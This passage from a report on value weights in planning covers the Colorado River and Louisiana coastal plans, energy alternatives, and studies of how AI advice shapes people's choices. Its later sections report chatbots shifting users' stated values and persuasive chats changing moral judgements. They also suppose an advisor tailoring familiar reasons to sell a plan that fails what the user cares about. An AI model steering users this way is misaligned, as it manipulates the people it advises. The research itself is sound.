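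Three days after the Record of Decision, Nevada became the first state to sue, Rodas (2026) reported in *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds*. It asked a federal judge to block the framework. Nevada argued that a flawed review and analysis threatened to put the shortages on the three Lower Basin states, according to Law360's *Nevada Challenges Feds' Plan For Colorado River Shortages*. The suit surprised some observers. Nevada's chief negotiator had warned against going to court for years, Rothberg (2026) recalled in *The Colorado River enters the courts*. In *Utah House speaker criticizes Nevada's Colorado River lawsuit*, Larsen (2026) wrote that the speaker, from the Upper Basin, criticised Nevada for making a "difficult situation more difficult".

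Arizona's water department asked to join Nevada's case on 16 October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). The state alleges that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). The Central Arizona Project, which brings river water to the most populated parts of the state, asked to join later that month.

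The Lower Basin states were still negotiating with each other while the case went on. The project's general manager said the project was working to finalise an agreement with California and Nevada that would provide certainty through 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *Colorado River water fight escalates as Arizona heavyweight to join Trump lawsuit*). By 6 November, the federal government had asked for more time to respond to the lawsuit (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

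### One river and no comparison case

The seven states did not agree on long-term rules, even after three years of analysis, training webinars and access to the online tool. This does not show that the methods failed, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. There was no similar river with the same drought and laws where planners used ordinary forecasts.

Comparing the outcome with earlier negotiations doesn't solve this problem. The states did reach agreements in previous rounds, including a drought plan in 2019, but they had more water to divide. When Interior signed the Record of Decision, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. The previous winter's snowpack was the lowest on record. The water shortage alone may have made agreement harder.

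Agreement is also an incomplete measure of success. The states supported the earlier deals, yet the reservoirs kept falling, and Interior now says those deals were not robust enough. A good analysis could even make agreement harder by showing each state exactly what it stands to lose. The Colorado case can't confirm this. According to Rothberg, the states negotiated mostly behind closed doors and left little official record, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone changed position because of a robustness score.

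Much of the dispute was about legal rights as well as priorities. States that disagree about who must give up water under a century-old compact may not get closer to agreement by comparing how often Lake Powell falls below 3,500 feet. A simulation can estimate how each reading of the law would affect the reservoirs, but courts or negotiators have to decide which reading is correct.

The record does show that the online tool shaped parts of two alternatives and that the analysis identified droughts that would defeat particular rules. The executive summary of the final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), also openly describes the main trade-off between delivering water and keeping it in storage, and warns that even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise the reservoirs in critically dry futures. All this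 improved disclosure, although ordinary forecasts might have produced some of the same gains.

Reclamation's example schedule puts a review of the rules in October 2027 and the deadline for any joint recommendations from the parties in May 2028. Officials could publish their priorities among deliveries, storage and other objectives before choosing the next rules, and let the states test the choice against their own weights. Researchers could learn more from that round by asking negotiators beforehand which plans they would accept, then recording whether the analysis changed their answers.

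## Coastal, water and energy infrastructure plans

Federal officials managing the Colorado River published the trade-offs between their plans but not the weights behind their choice. Louisiana's coastal planners did publish weights, so an outsider can test the recommendation more directly by changing the weights to see whether the recommendation changes. The test gives an odd result because the published weights did not control the trade-off between the plan's two main goals.

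### How Louisiana chose its projects

Coastal Louisiana lost about 4,800 square kilometres of land between 1932 and 2016. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, the state legislature set up the Coastal Protection and Restoration Authority (CPRA) to write and regularly update a master plan. *Louisiana’s 2012 Coastal Master Plan* (Peyronnin, Green and colleagues, 2013) describes how the authority cut a list of 1,500 candidate projects to 397. The projects included levees, marshes built from dredged sediment, and diversions that let the Mississippi carry sediment into wetlands. Building everything under consideration would have cost more than $200 billion, according to the slides *Applying a Planning Tool for the Louisiana Coastal Master Plan* (Groves, Sharon and Knopman, 2012). The state chose a plan with 109 projects, costing $50 billion over 50 years.

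RAND built a program called the Planning Tool to help choose them. Simulation models first estimated what each project would do to flood damage and land area. The tool then searched for the best combination it could afford. In simplified form, it solved this problem:

maximise: sum of (flood damage avoided × I) + sum of (land built or kept × I)

subject to: cost of chosen flood projects ≤ flood budget

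and: cost of chosen restoration projects ≤ restoration budget

I equals 1 if the tool selects a project and 0 if it rejects it. The tool also had to keep the plan within the available sediment, leave enough water in the river for shipping and drinking, and avoid selecting incompatible projects.

The objective in the 2012 and 2017 plans had four equally weighted parts: flood protection and land, each measured in the near term and the long term (Groves, Panis and Wilson, 2021, *Planning Tool Approach*). The planners had dozens of other measures, from oyster habitat to historic buildings, but left them out of the formula because it would have been hard to put them on one scale, interpret the total, or find weights that represented the range of stakeholders' views. They used some of these measures as minimum requirements instead.

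### The budget split mattered more than the weights

Giving flood protection and land equal weights had almost no effect on the balance between them. Each goal had its own budget, and the tool assumed that flood projects affected only flood risk and restoration projects affected only land, so it could solve for each goal separately.

Suppose two levees and two marshes cost $5 billion each. The levees would remove 10 and 6 percent of expected flood damage, and the marshes would prevent 8 and 3 percent of land loss. With $5 billion each for flood protection and restoration, the tool picks the better levee and the better marsh. Tripling the weight on land does not change these choices, but moving the $5 billion flood budget to restoration replaces the levee with the second marsh. A minimum requirement that depends on both land and flood risk, such as support for oil and gas communities, can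 make the weights matter by linking the choice of levee to the choice of marsh.

The split of the money between restoration and flood protection was therefore the real value weight. For 2017, CPRA gave the tool's developers three initial funding scenarios. The $50 billion and $60 billion scenarios divided the money evenly, while the $40 billion scenario gave restoration $22.4 billion and flood protection $17.6 billion. If an AI advisor used separate budgets, readers could see all its published weights and still miss the value choice made in dividing the money.

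CPRA made these choices, with advice from stakeholders and the public. Peyronnin and colleagues, several of whom worked there, explain that decision makers could set the total budget, the split, the near-term and long-term goals, and the minimum requirements. A group of stakeholders discussed disputed issues as the plan developed, and focus groups represented fisheries, navigation, and oil and gas. CPRA also held public meetings and commissioned a telephone poll.

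### What happened when planners changed the balance

Louisiana's 2012 coastal planners varied the funding split and the balance between near-term and long-term benefits. Groves, Sharon and Knopman (2012), in *Planning Tool to Support Louisiana's Decisionmaking on Coastal Protection and Restoration*, report total budgets ranging from $20 billion to $100 billion.

The planners also raised the minimum requirements step by step and recorded how much each step reduced the land total. Requiring better conditions for navigation reduced it slightly at first, then a great deal. Requiring more shrimp habitat also reduced it. These results show people how much land they would give up for another goal, without asking them for a weight. If 1,000 more units of shrimp habitat meant 20 fewer square kilometres of land, for example, a shrimper and a homeowner could argue about whether that is a good trade.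 The procedure can also find compromises that a weighted sum misses, such as plan C in the reservoir example.

Public objections changed at least one decision. The draft plan proposed a levee at Lake Charles, which caused concern. From the tool's results, the planners judged that dropping it from the plan would increase flood risk too much, so the final plan kept the levee but delayed construction to allow more study.

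In CPRA's words, the *2012 Coastal Master Plan* "strike[s] a balance" between immediate relief and large-scale work. Reclamation used similar language about the Colorado, but in Louisiana a reader can find the rule used, which gave near-term and long-term results equal weight. The tool scored each project's results only in selected years, which for land were years 20 and 50.

For 2023, the planners replaced the snapshots with an average over all 50 years. This was partly a technical improvement, because an unusually good or bad year 20 could previously help or hurt a project. It also changed whose benefits counted. Suppose a marsh provides 20 square kilometres of land from year 5 to year 44 and then disappears, while a river diversion adds 1 square kilometre a year from year 21 onwards.

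| Land, in square kilometres | Marsh | Diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Year 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Year 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Average of the two snapshots | 10 | 15 |
| Average over all 50 years | 16 | 9.3 |
| Average over years 41 to 50 | 8 | 25.5 |

The old rule selects the diversion, while the new one selects the marsh. Groves and colleagues warned that the new formula could select a plan with no net benefit by year 50, so they added a minimum amount of land for the last decade, to be set during the analysis. This threshold, rather than a published pair of weights, then determined the balance between generations. With a minimum of 10 square kilometres, the diversion would be selected again.

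### Counting houses instead of dollars

The 2012 and 2017 formulas measured flood damage in dollars and counted a dollar of avoided damage the same in every community, which favours protecting expensive houses. For example, one levee might protect 100 houses worth $600,000 each, and another 200 houses worth $200,000 each. If each levee prevents yearly damage equal to a tenth of the houses' value, the first saves $6 million a year and the second $4 million. But the second prevents the equivalent of 20 destroyed houses a year, compared with 10 for the first.

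After input from stakeholders and focus groups, the planners added a measure of structural damage that leaves out property values, according to CPRA's *Metrics/Special Interests* (2023). If the better levee on each measure scores 1 and the other scores in proportion, the second levee wins once structural damage gets more than 40 percent of the weight. The 2021 methods report left open both that weight and whether to combine the two measures, but the tool's final version included an equity-based measure among its main criteria, as Wilson, Panis and colleagues (2023) note in *Planning Tool Methods and Results*. This is the clearest case in Louisiana of outsiders changing the formula itself, because they changed what it measured, which users could not have done by adjusting the original four weights.

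### Projects that appear on both lists

The 2023 tool also added a way to choose projects that are robust across futures. It found the best list of projects for each of two scenarios, in which sea levels rise by 0.5 or 0.77 metres over 50 years, and kept the projects on both lists. These cost less than the budget, so the tool raised the budget in each scenario and repeated the search until the shared projects cost as much as the original budget allowed. In a trial with 2017 data, one wetland project in Terrebonne was at first only on the list for the higher sea-level rise. It was on both lists once the budget for the first period reached $17.5 billion.

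Planners could run the same procedure on value weights, making one list of projects for each party's weights instead of one for each sea level. This would suit an investment plan better than a choice between three reservoir plans, because parties could agree on some of a hundred projects while disagreeing on the rest. But the shared projects can fail a minimum requirement that each full list meets, a problem Groves and colleagues found in the sea-level version. One possible remedy they gave was to lower the requirement, which would be another value choice.

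In slides about early work on the 2029 plan, Wilson (2025) shows that some projects rank relatively better in one of the two scenarios and some in the other.

### Open weights and a later change of course

An outsider could find the weights used in Louisiana, since the reports give the formula, the equal weights and the 2017 budget splits. Changing the weights was harder. RAND planned to release a public workbook of the 2012 results, but a workbook only lets people compare plans the team has already calculated. To test a new budget split, they would have to run the optimisation again with the project data.

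The plan nonetheless won wide support, and the legislature passed it unanimously in May 2012, as Groves, Fischbach and colleagues (2013) report in *Taking a Comprehensive Planning Approach to Address Coastal Vulnerabilities*. They credit the approach, which they helped build, with helping people decide despite different preferences about flood protection, restoration and the economy. A simpler explanation for at least some of the agreement is that Louisiana was choosing new projects, with money it had not yet secured, while the Colorado River states were dividing up losses.

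Later officials did not have to keep the balance, either. The current state administration has cancelled two large river diversions, Mid-Barataria and Mid-Breton. In *Louisiana’s New Coastal Spending Plan Cuts Back on Restoration*, Restore the Mississippi River Delta objects that the spending plan for fiscal year 2027 cuts restoration money for the south-east of the state by two-thirds. The coalition campaigns for diversions, so it is not neutral, but its complaint is about the trade-off in the table above. It argues that the new barrier islands and land bridges start to erode once construction stops, while diversions would build land for decades. It also wants CPRA to be more open about how it selects projects. Disclosing the weights in a master plan does little for the public if yearly spending decisions follow other priorities.

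### From the cheapest plan to many good ones

Water and energy planners have traditionally looked for the cheapest plan that meets demand. Guidance for English water companies now calls for a "best value" plan that also considers benefits to customers, the environment and society. Water Resources South East, an alliance of six companies, plans on this basis, and its proposals include a reservoir near Abingdon that local campaigners oppose. To check whether the reservoir deserves the "best value" label, an outsider would need the scores, scales and weights used for it and for the rejected options.

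Energy researchers have a method that puts off the weights and widens the list of plans first. It is called modelling to generate alternatives, and researchers had applied it to land use by 1982. The analyst finds the cheapest plan, accepts a small rise in cost, and then searches for plans that are as different as possible within the new limit:

minimise: w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … subject to: cost ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest cost

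Each x is a feature of the plan, such as the amount of heat from one technology. The slack, ε, is the extra cost allowed. The w's only set the direction of the search and are not value weights. Setting one of them to 1 and the rest to 0 finds the plan that uses the least of that technology, and setting it to −1 finds the plan that uses the most.

A hypothetical town needs 100 gigawatt-hours of heat a year. Heat pumps cost €50,000 per gigawatt-hour, wood boilers €55,000 and geothermal heat €60,000. The town will accept a cost up to 10 percent above the minimum.

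| Search | Heat pumps | Wood | Geothermal | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 100 | 0 | 0 | €5.0 million |
| Fewest heat pumps | 0 | 100 | 0 | €5.5 million |
| Most geothermal | 50 | 0 | 50 | €5.5 million |

An advisor that only minimised cost would recommend heat pumps without telling residents that half a million euros a year could buy a completely different system. Some residents might want that system because they distrust electricity prices, while others might hate the idea of lorries full of wood.

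Pareto exploration would reveal the same choices if the analyst had included price risk and lorry traffic as objectives. Allowing slack can turn up a useful plan even when the analyst forgot the objective that makes it attractive. But the size of the slack is also a value choice, because at 5 percent the town could replace only half of its heat pumps, and the all-wood plan would drop off the list.

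### Eleven sets of values for one campus

The standard method generates plans that differ in technology, which may not be the difference people care about. It can also produce more plans than anyone can take in. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) tackled both problems by asking people for their objectives before the search for plans and for their weights after it.

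They studied Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, which has about 37,600 students and must find a carbon-free energy supply by 2045. The researchers interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff, energy experts and a climate campaigner, and drew up eleven measures of success. These covered costs, environmental effects, security of supply, ease of construction and life on campus. For most measures, they put the technologies that raised the measure most in one group and those that raised it least in another. The model then searched for plans that used as much or as little of each group as possible, at five levels of slack from 1 to 30 percent. Together with a standard search by technology, this produced 691 plans, some of them identical.

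In a second round, eleven participants (one of them a pair who answered jointly) gave weights by the swing method. They also said whether a very good result on one objective could make up for a very bad one on another. Most rejected the weighted sum on those grounds. Bergup and colleagues therefore combined the scores with a formula that punishes extremes:

value = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + …)^(1/γ)

Here v is a plan's score on an objective, from 0 to 1. At γ = 1 the formula is an ordinary weighted sum. The researchers used γ = 0.2, which favours compromises, as the square-root curve does in the reservoir example. With equal weights, plans A and B score only 0.03 each, while C still scores 0.45. Eleven people on one campus can't show how most people think, but they did reject the assumption that makes plan C lose.

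No plan ranked in the top 10 percent for every participant. The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th, depending on the participant. Bergup and colleagues take this as a sign that people will accept extra cost to get other things they want. That is plausible, but the participants were not asked to pay the extra cost, and the cheapest plan still ranked above at least 70 percent of the plans for every participant. Its exact rank also depends on which other plans the search happened to produce.

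The results for individual technologies were more useful. Before the researchers applied anyone's values, grid electricity was the only technology that every plan clearly needed. In each participant's top 10 percent of plans, deep geothermal heat and waste heat from the data centre always ran at full capacity. Within this model, the university could treat both as safe choices under all eleven sets of weights. Participants differed over how to supply the remaining heat. Two who worried about unstable energy prices leaned towards wood pellets and away from electric heat pumps, while the top plans for one who cared a lot about investment costs used more biomethane. People with similar rankings often came from different institutional groups, so an advisor that assigned one set of weights to "students" and another to "management" would have misread them.

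It is less certain that the new search method itself made the difference. It found a wider range of results than the standard search on four measures, including investment cost and use of campus land. But on all four, the new method varied the capacity that the university would build, whereas the standard search varied only the energy generated. Some of the gain may have come from that change rather than from the participants' objectives. The model also did not cover technical reliability, which several people cared about, and it left out options they had suggested, such as heat from a nearby wastewater plant, because data were missing.

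An outsider can see all eleven sets of weights in a chart, with the names removed. The software for ranking plans is free online, and a basic version of the campus energy model is public. The remaining data are available on request, so someone who obtained the 691 plans' scores could enter different weights and see how the ranking changes. This comes closer to passing the test than Louisiana's plan did, but the stakes were much lower because the researchers were demonstrating a method and nobody had to build the top-ranked plan.

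## How people respond to trade-off displays and to AI advice

The ranking of energy plans in Bochum rested on weights that eleven people stated. This assumes that people know roughly what they value, can express it in numbers, and won't change their answers just because the options are presented differently. Few researchers have checked these assumptions. Phadnis et al. (2017) searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students. Two tested the effect of scenarios on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023), Andrew Parker, a behavioural scientist at RAND, said such research is scarce partly because few people make these decisions, their time is expensive, and their work is hard to reproduce in an experiment.

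### Four workshops in southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to about 800,000 people in southern California. RAND researchers presented their analysis of its 20-year plan in four workshops with managers, technical staff, local elected officials and community stakeholders, and surveyed the participants throughout. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the process, and *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) summarises the results.

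The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and robust decision making with scenario discovery. The traditional version combined each of two climates with the agency either meeting or missing its goals, such as recycling more water. In the hotter, drier climate, shortages occurred in 19 percent of years if the agency met its goals and 42 percent if it missed them. For scenario discovery, the researchers ran the plan in 200 futures. The plan cost more than $3.75 billion in 120 of them, and three factors explained 70 percent of those cases.

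Participants rated two of the approaches as follows:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Gives results that planners can use | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Shows how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The last row matters for an AI advisor that reports the conditions under which its plan fails, because people who found such a report useful still doubted that they could explain it to the decision-makers.

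The fourth workshop compared ways to display the robust decision making results. Afterwards, 35 percent of participants said the consequences of bad climate change looked more serious than before, 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75 percent were more confident that its planners could manage the effects. Lempert does not report how many people took part or how many changed their views in the opposite direction. Support for investing early in water efficiency also rose, and the agency decided to do more of it.

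The workshops had no control group, and people who spend hours discussing drought with experts might come away more worried whatever charts they see. The survey results also concern beliefs more than values. A participant who came to support more spending on efficiency may have kept the same priorities and begun to expect less rain.

### Colorado managers and a Pareto set

Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling's *Participatory Framework for Assessment and Improvement of Tools (ParFAIT)* (2017) came closer to testing how people respond to trade-offs between objectives. It sets out five stages, including two workshops, for finding out why water agencies rarely use optimisation tools. Managers from six water suppliers on Colorado's Front Range first helped design a realistic test problem. An evolutionary algorithm, the kind of search used for the Red River, then produced plans for it, and managers worked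 with the resulting trade-offs in the second workshop.

Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling, in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, found that more information about the trade-offs often led managers to revise their views, and that the views diverged. This is evidence against expecting a Pareto set to produce agreement, and it lends a little support to the suspicion that good analysis can make agreement harder. It is also a fairly good sign for disclosing trade-offs, because a single recommended plan could have hidden those differences.

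These workshops had no control group either. Managers who had the same time to think but saw no trade-offs might also have changed their minds, so we can't tell how much of the divergence came from the display. The participants were also professionals working on an invented problem, so they didn't stand to lose any water themselves.

A display can also show more than people can use. Osika and colleagues cite evidence of a "ceiling" on how many dimensions a decision maker can consider at once. They add that line charts like Reclamation's become cluttered when there are many plans. A designer can highlight the best plan on each objective, but those extreme plans may not be the most suitable. In the reservoir example, this would highlight A and B but not C.

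### Scenarios against forecasts

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) was the only one of the three planning studies with a proper comparison group. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, balancing economic and environmental objectives under great uncertainty. One group used a computer display built around scenarios, and the other used one built around forecasts.

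In the talk reported by Maven's Notebook, co-author Parker described what is evidently the same experiment. The researchers randomly assigned people to the displays. Of the 79 possible policy combinations, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust across futures. Both groups explored the options in similar ways and found the high-value strategies equally often, but the scenario group was more likely to choose one of the five robust ones.

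Gong and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the scenario group's attention to worst-case futures. The forecast group was more likely to report picturing a single future and planning for it. Only that group saw concrete likelihoods, which did not appear to help.

So the form of a display can change what people choose. Whether the scenario group chose better depends partly on values, because a robust strategy is a better fit for people who fear a collapse of the fishery than for people who can absorb a few bad years. Participants could also be cautious while giving up little expected value, since the robust strategies were among those with a high expected value. Where caution means giving up a lot, a display that draws attention to the worst case would push people towards a real sacrifice. The experiment compared two displays of uncertainty, so it can't show how people would respond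 to a Pareto set or to different value weights.

Parker warned that adding details to a written scenario can make it feel more likely, even though each detail makes it less probable. For example, a hot future with sprawling cities may seem more plausible than a hot future alone. An AI advisor that described drought vividly and river damage dully could bias the decision towards water supply, even if it reported every number correctly.

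### Three faults in stated weights

Asking people for numbers has problems of its own, which decision analysts have studied since long before language models.

People often ignore the range of outcomes when they set weights. Suppose the best and worst plans differ by 100 million cubic metres of water a year for one reservoir and by only 10 million for another. A resident who gives supply a weight of 0.6 and ecology 0.4 in both cases is trading the same improvement in ecology for 67 million cubic metres in the first case and 6.7 million in the second. To keep the first exchange rate, the resident would have to lower the supply weight to about 0.13 in the second case. In an experiment published in 1993, von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. Swing weighting draws attention to the range but does not guarantee that people will adjust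 enough for it.

Another fault is to spread weights too evenly, which analysts call equalising bias. With only two objectives, it may not change one person's choice, since a farmer who means 0.6 but says 0.55 still prefers plan A. But it can change the result when an analyst combines several people's weights. Minimax regret picks plan C, the compromise, for farmers at 0.6 and anglers at 0.4, but not if both groups state weights more than halfway to 0.5.

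Finally, an objective tends to gain weight when an analyst splits it into parts. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt tested this in 1988 by having people weight three objectives that the researchers had split into three to six attributes. The parts described in more detail got significantly more weight. Splitting ecology into fish and wetlands put plan B first when an analyst used equal weights, and this finding suggests the split could also raise the weight that residents themselves give ecology.

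An AI advisor that asks for weights in conversation chooses the ranges, the wording and the level of detail, so it can trigger all of these faults. It could also check for them, for example by asking the resident whether 6.7 million cubic metres is really the most they would give up.

### A short conversation can shift values

The conversation itself may also change what people report. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this in a preregistered experiment. They randomly assigned 200 American adults to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or a control group, with 50 people in each.

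Participants worked through three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner is happy. For each one, they wrote advice to the person facing it and then filled in a questionnaire about their own values. Only the second dilemma involved AI. The three chatbot groups discussed it for up to ten minutes with a model acting as a "thinking partner". The model's instructions named no values and forbade it to recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The control group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations and could not reply.

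On the questionnaire, participants rated how much they resembled people described to them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Rahman and colleagues subtracted the score for social values, such as caring for others, security and tradition, from the score for personal values, such as independence and achievement. The table shows how much this difference changed from each group's starting point, compared with the control group.

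| Model | After the conversation | After the next dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | No significant difference |
| Claude | +0.38 | No significant difference |
| Gemini | +0.31 | No significant difference |

These shifts are about 0.4 to 0.5 of the initial standard deviation between people, a small to medium effect. They moved each chatbot group's average from the social side of the scale to the personal side. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Concern for others barely fell in absolute terms, but it counted for less relative to the other values.

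The shift had disappeared by the next task, only minutes later. Even a brief shift could matter, though, because people often consult an advisor while they are making up their minds. The third dilemma was also on a new topic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of the change of subject. The shift might last longer for a water board that spends months on one decision with the same chatbot.

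Other influences have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to persuade people changed their moral judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no effect.

The cause of the shift is less certain than the shift itself. The chatbot groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so extra thinking may explain some of the shift. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which option participants recommended, so the experiment shows a change in reported priorities but not whether that change affected anyone's advice. There is also no sound way to convert 0.4 points on this questionnaire into a change in the weight on water supply.

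### Agreeing with the reasons but not the decision

An advisor can also suit a person's values in one respect but not another. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed each person three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation.

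For a user who values caring for others above achievement, the first advisor would recommend going to the party because being there shows care. The second would also recommend going, but because it strengthens the user's reputation. The third would recommend staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

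The third advisor, which shared the participant's reasons but made the opposite decision, was the most popular, with 40 percent of the choices. The advisor that matched on both got 31 percent, and the one that matched only on the decision got 29 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that starts from what they care about.

Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from a general questionnaire rather than asking what the person would do. Someone who cares a lot about friends may still think it sensible to stay home and prepare, in which case the "opposite" decision was the one they wanted. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not match people's actual decisions.

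The preference also faded when participants chose advisors for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job applicants. They could now refuse all three advisors, and did so in 12 percent of cases when the advisor would only be consulted, 27 percent when it would draft a message for review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. The 27 percent figure comes from different tasks, but the other two come from the same six, so they support the conclusion that people grow warier as the AI gets more control. All the tasks were hypothetical, and participants chose without seeing how the advisors would handle them.

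The way the study's materials were written may be its most troubling part for planning advice. GPT-5.5 wrote replies that defended either decision with either value, and human annotators could reliably identify the intended decision and value. A similar model could presumably defend plan A to an angler by appealing to river health, perhaps arguing that a secure water supply prevents emergency pumping later. The angler would hear familiar reasons and might not notice that the plan scores zero on ecology. An advisor that tailors its reasons to the user therefore also needs to show the scores.

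### When to ask for the weights

If advice changes the values it is meant to serve, weights collected after the conversation depend partly on the advisor. Random errors in people's answers tend to cancel out in a large group, but a shared shift does not, and all three chatbots moved people in the same direction. In the valley of 51 farmers and 49 anglers, the average supply weight was 0.502 and plan A won. A common shift of only 0.003 towards ecology would put plan B first, and the advisor could still truthfully report that it had followed the residents' own weights.

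Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, collecting them independently of the AI, or asking again after a delay. Measuring values beforehand is easy, but early answers aren't necessarily truer. Osika and colleagues point to research suggesting that people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose. The Colorado managers revised their views after seeing trade-offs, and a water board that learned how much river habitat a plan would destroy would have good reason to do the same.

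It would make more sense to record weights before and after the chatbot discussion and show people the difference. If a board member's supply weight went from 0.45 to 0.55, the recommendation would change from plan B to plan A, and the member could be asked why the weight changed. Giving some members the same facts on a fixed page, as Rahman and colleagues did with their control group, would help separate what people learned from how the chatbot steered the discussion.

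None of these studies compared a language model that shows people a Pareto set with one that gives them a single answer. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* recommended nothing, those in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* each recommended one option, and the fishery experiment compared two kinds of display. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning people to a model that recommends plan A or to one that shows plans A, B and C with their scores. They could then check whether participants know that A comes first only if supply gets more than half the weight, and whether anyone chooses C. How much participants liked the advisor would be a poor measure of its influence, because in Rahman and colleagues' experiment these ratings did not predict whose values had changed.

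## Tests of AI systems that use several objectives or uncertain weights

Asking people for their value weights is slow, so some researchers have language models role-play those people instead. A clinic could ask three AI agents how patients, doctors and schedulers would trade waiting time against overtime, and get an answer within minutes. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such weights are reliable enough to use, then feeds them into a robust planning method. It is the most direct test so far of such a method on AI-supplied weights.

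### Three agents schedule a clinic

In the audit, the researchers get weights from the agents, check whether those weights behave sensibly, and turn their spread into a set of plausible weights. They then compare the plan that scores best under the average weights with the plan that has the best worst-case score across the set.

In the first test, three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, acted as agents for patients, the doctor and the clinic's schedulers. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers varied the clinic's description between prompts, and the ratings mostly changed as expected. For example, when the session was running late, the agents rated overtime 2.5 points higher on average. Each agent also gave its own role's main concern more weight than the others did.

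The agents then saw each other's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. In one version they also exchanged reasons and objections. Their instructions were to stay faithful to their roles and not to change their ratings merely to create consensus. Boresta and colleagues had 12 measures of role difference, one for each agent under each of four clinic descriptions.

| | Role difference clear | Unclear | Reversed |
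|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging ratings | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging ratings and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After simple averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

After the agents exchanged ratings, the doctor agent gave overtime less weight than the other two did under all four descriptions, although its role included limiting overtime. Simple averaging could not have reversed the order of the ratings, because it moves every rating part of the way towards the group's mean.

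When the session was running late, the agents' weights were about twice as far apart after discussion as before. Their disagreements no longer followed the pattern their roles would suggest, so an analyst who checked only whether the agents still disagreed would have missed the problem.

The discussion also changed the plan. For the ordinary clinic description, the average weights before discussion led to a schedule in which seven patients waited a total of 86 minutes and nobody worked overtime. The average weights after either kind of discussion led to a schedule with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Patients might prefer the second schedule, but no patients or doctors took part in the discussions.

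### Guarding against the worst weights

To build the set of plausible weights, U, the researchers took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the agents' weights on each objective. U contains every combination within those ranges that adds up to 1, including combinations that no agent gave. The robust rule then selects the plan x that solves this problem:

minimise over x: max over w in U of w·f(x)

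Here f(x) lists the plan's waiting, idle time and overtime on comparable scales, so lower weighted totals are better. For each plan, the rule finds the weights that give the highest total. It then picks the plan whose highest total is lowest.

Robust and average weights produced different schedules in 10 of 16 comparisons. In one, the average-weight schedule had 50 minutes of waiting and 6 minutes of overtime, while the robust schedule had 23 minutes of waiting and 16 of overtime. The robust schedule scored 3.2 percent worse at the average weights and 4.4 percent better at its worst weights.

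This rule differs from minimax regret because it doesn't compare a plan's score with other plans' scores under the same weights. In the reservoir example, where higher scores are better, suppose the supply weight lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The worst totals are 0.20 for plan A, 0.40 for B and 0.45 for C, so the worst-score rule picks C, whereas minimax regret picks B.

The rule's choice also depends on where each scale starts. Adding 1 to every plan's supply score leaves the gaps between plans, and therefore the regrets, unchanged. But the worst totals become 0.40, 1.00 and 0.65, and the rule switches to B. Boresta and colleagues recognise this and keep their reference points fixed. An advisor using the rule would have to disclose those reference points along with its weights and scales.

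### Choices that followed the order of the options

The second test inferred weights from choices. Agents playing a patient, a physician and an operations manager chose between ways of running a minor injuries unit, which takes less urgent cases from an emergency department. Each of the eleven options had an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours, and all were Pareto-optimal. The agents saw every pair of options in both orders.

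Qwen3.5-9B mostly picked whichever option came first. A statistical model that used waiting times, opening hours and order predicted 85 to 90 percent of Qwen's choices on new pairs. A model that used only order did equally well, because both models predicted the first option every time. When one option was better on both waiting time and opening hours, the three agents picked the worse option in 6 of 30 cases, always when it came first.

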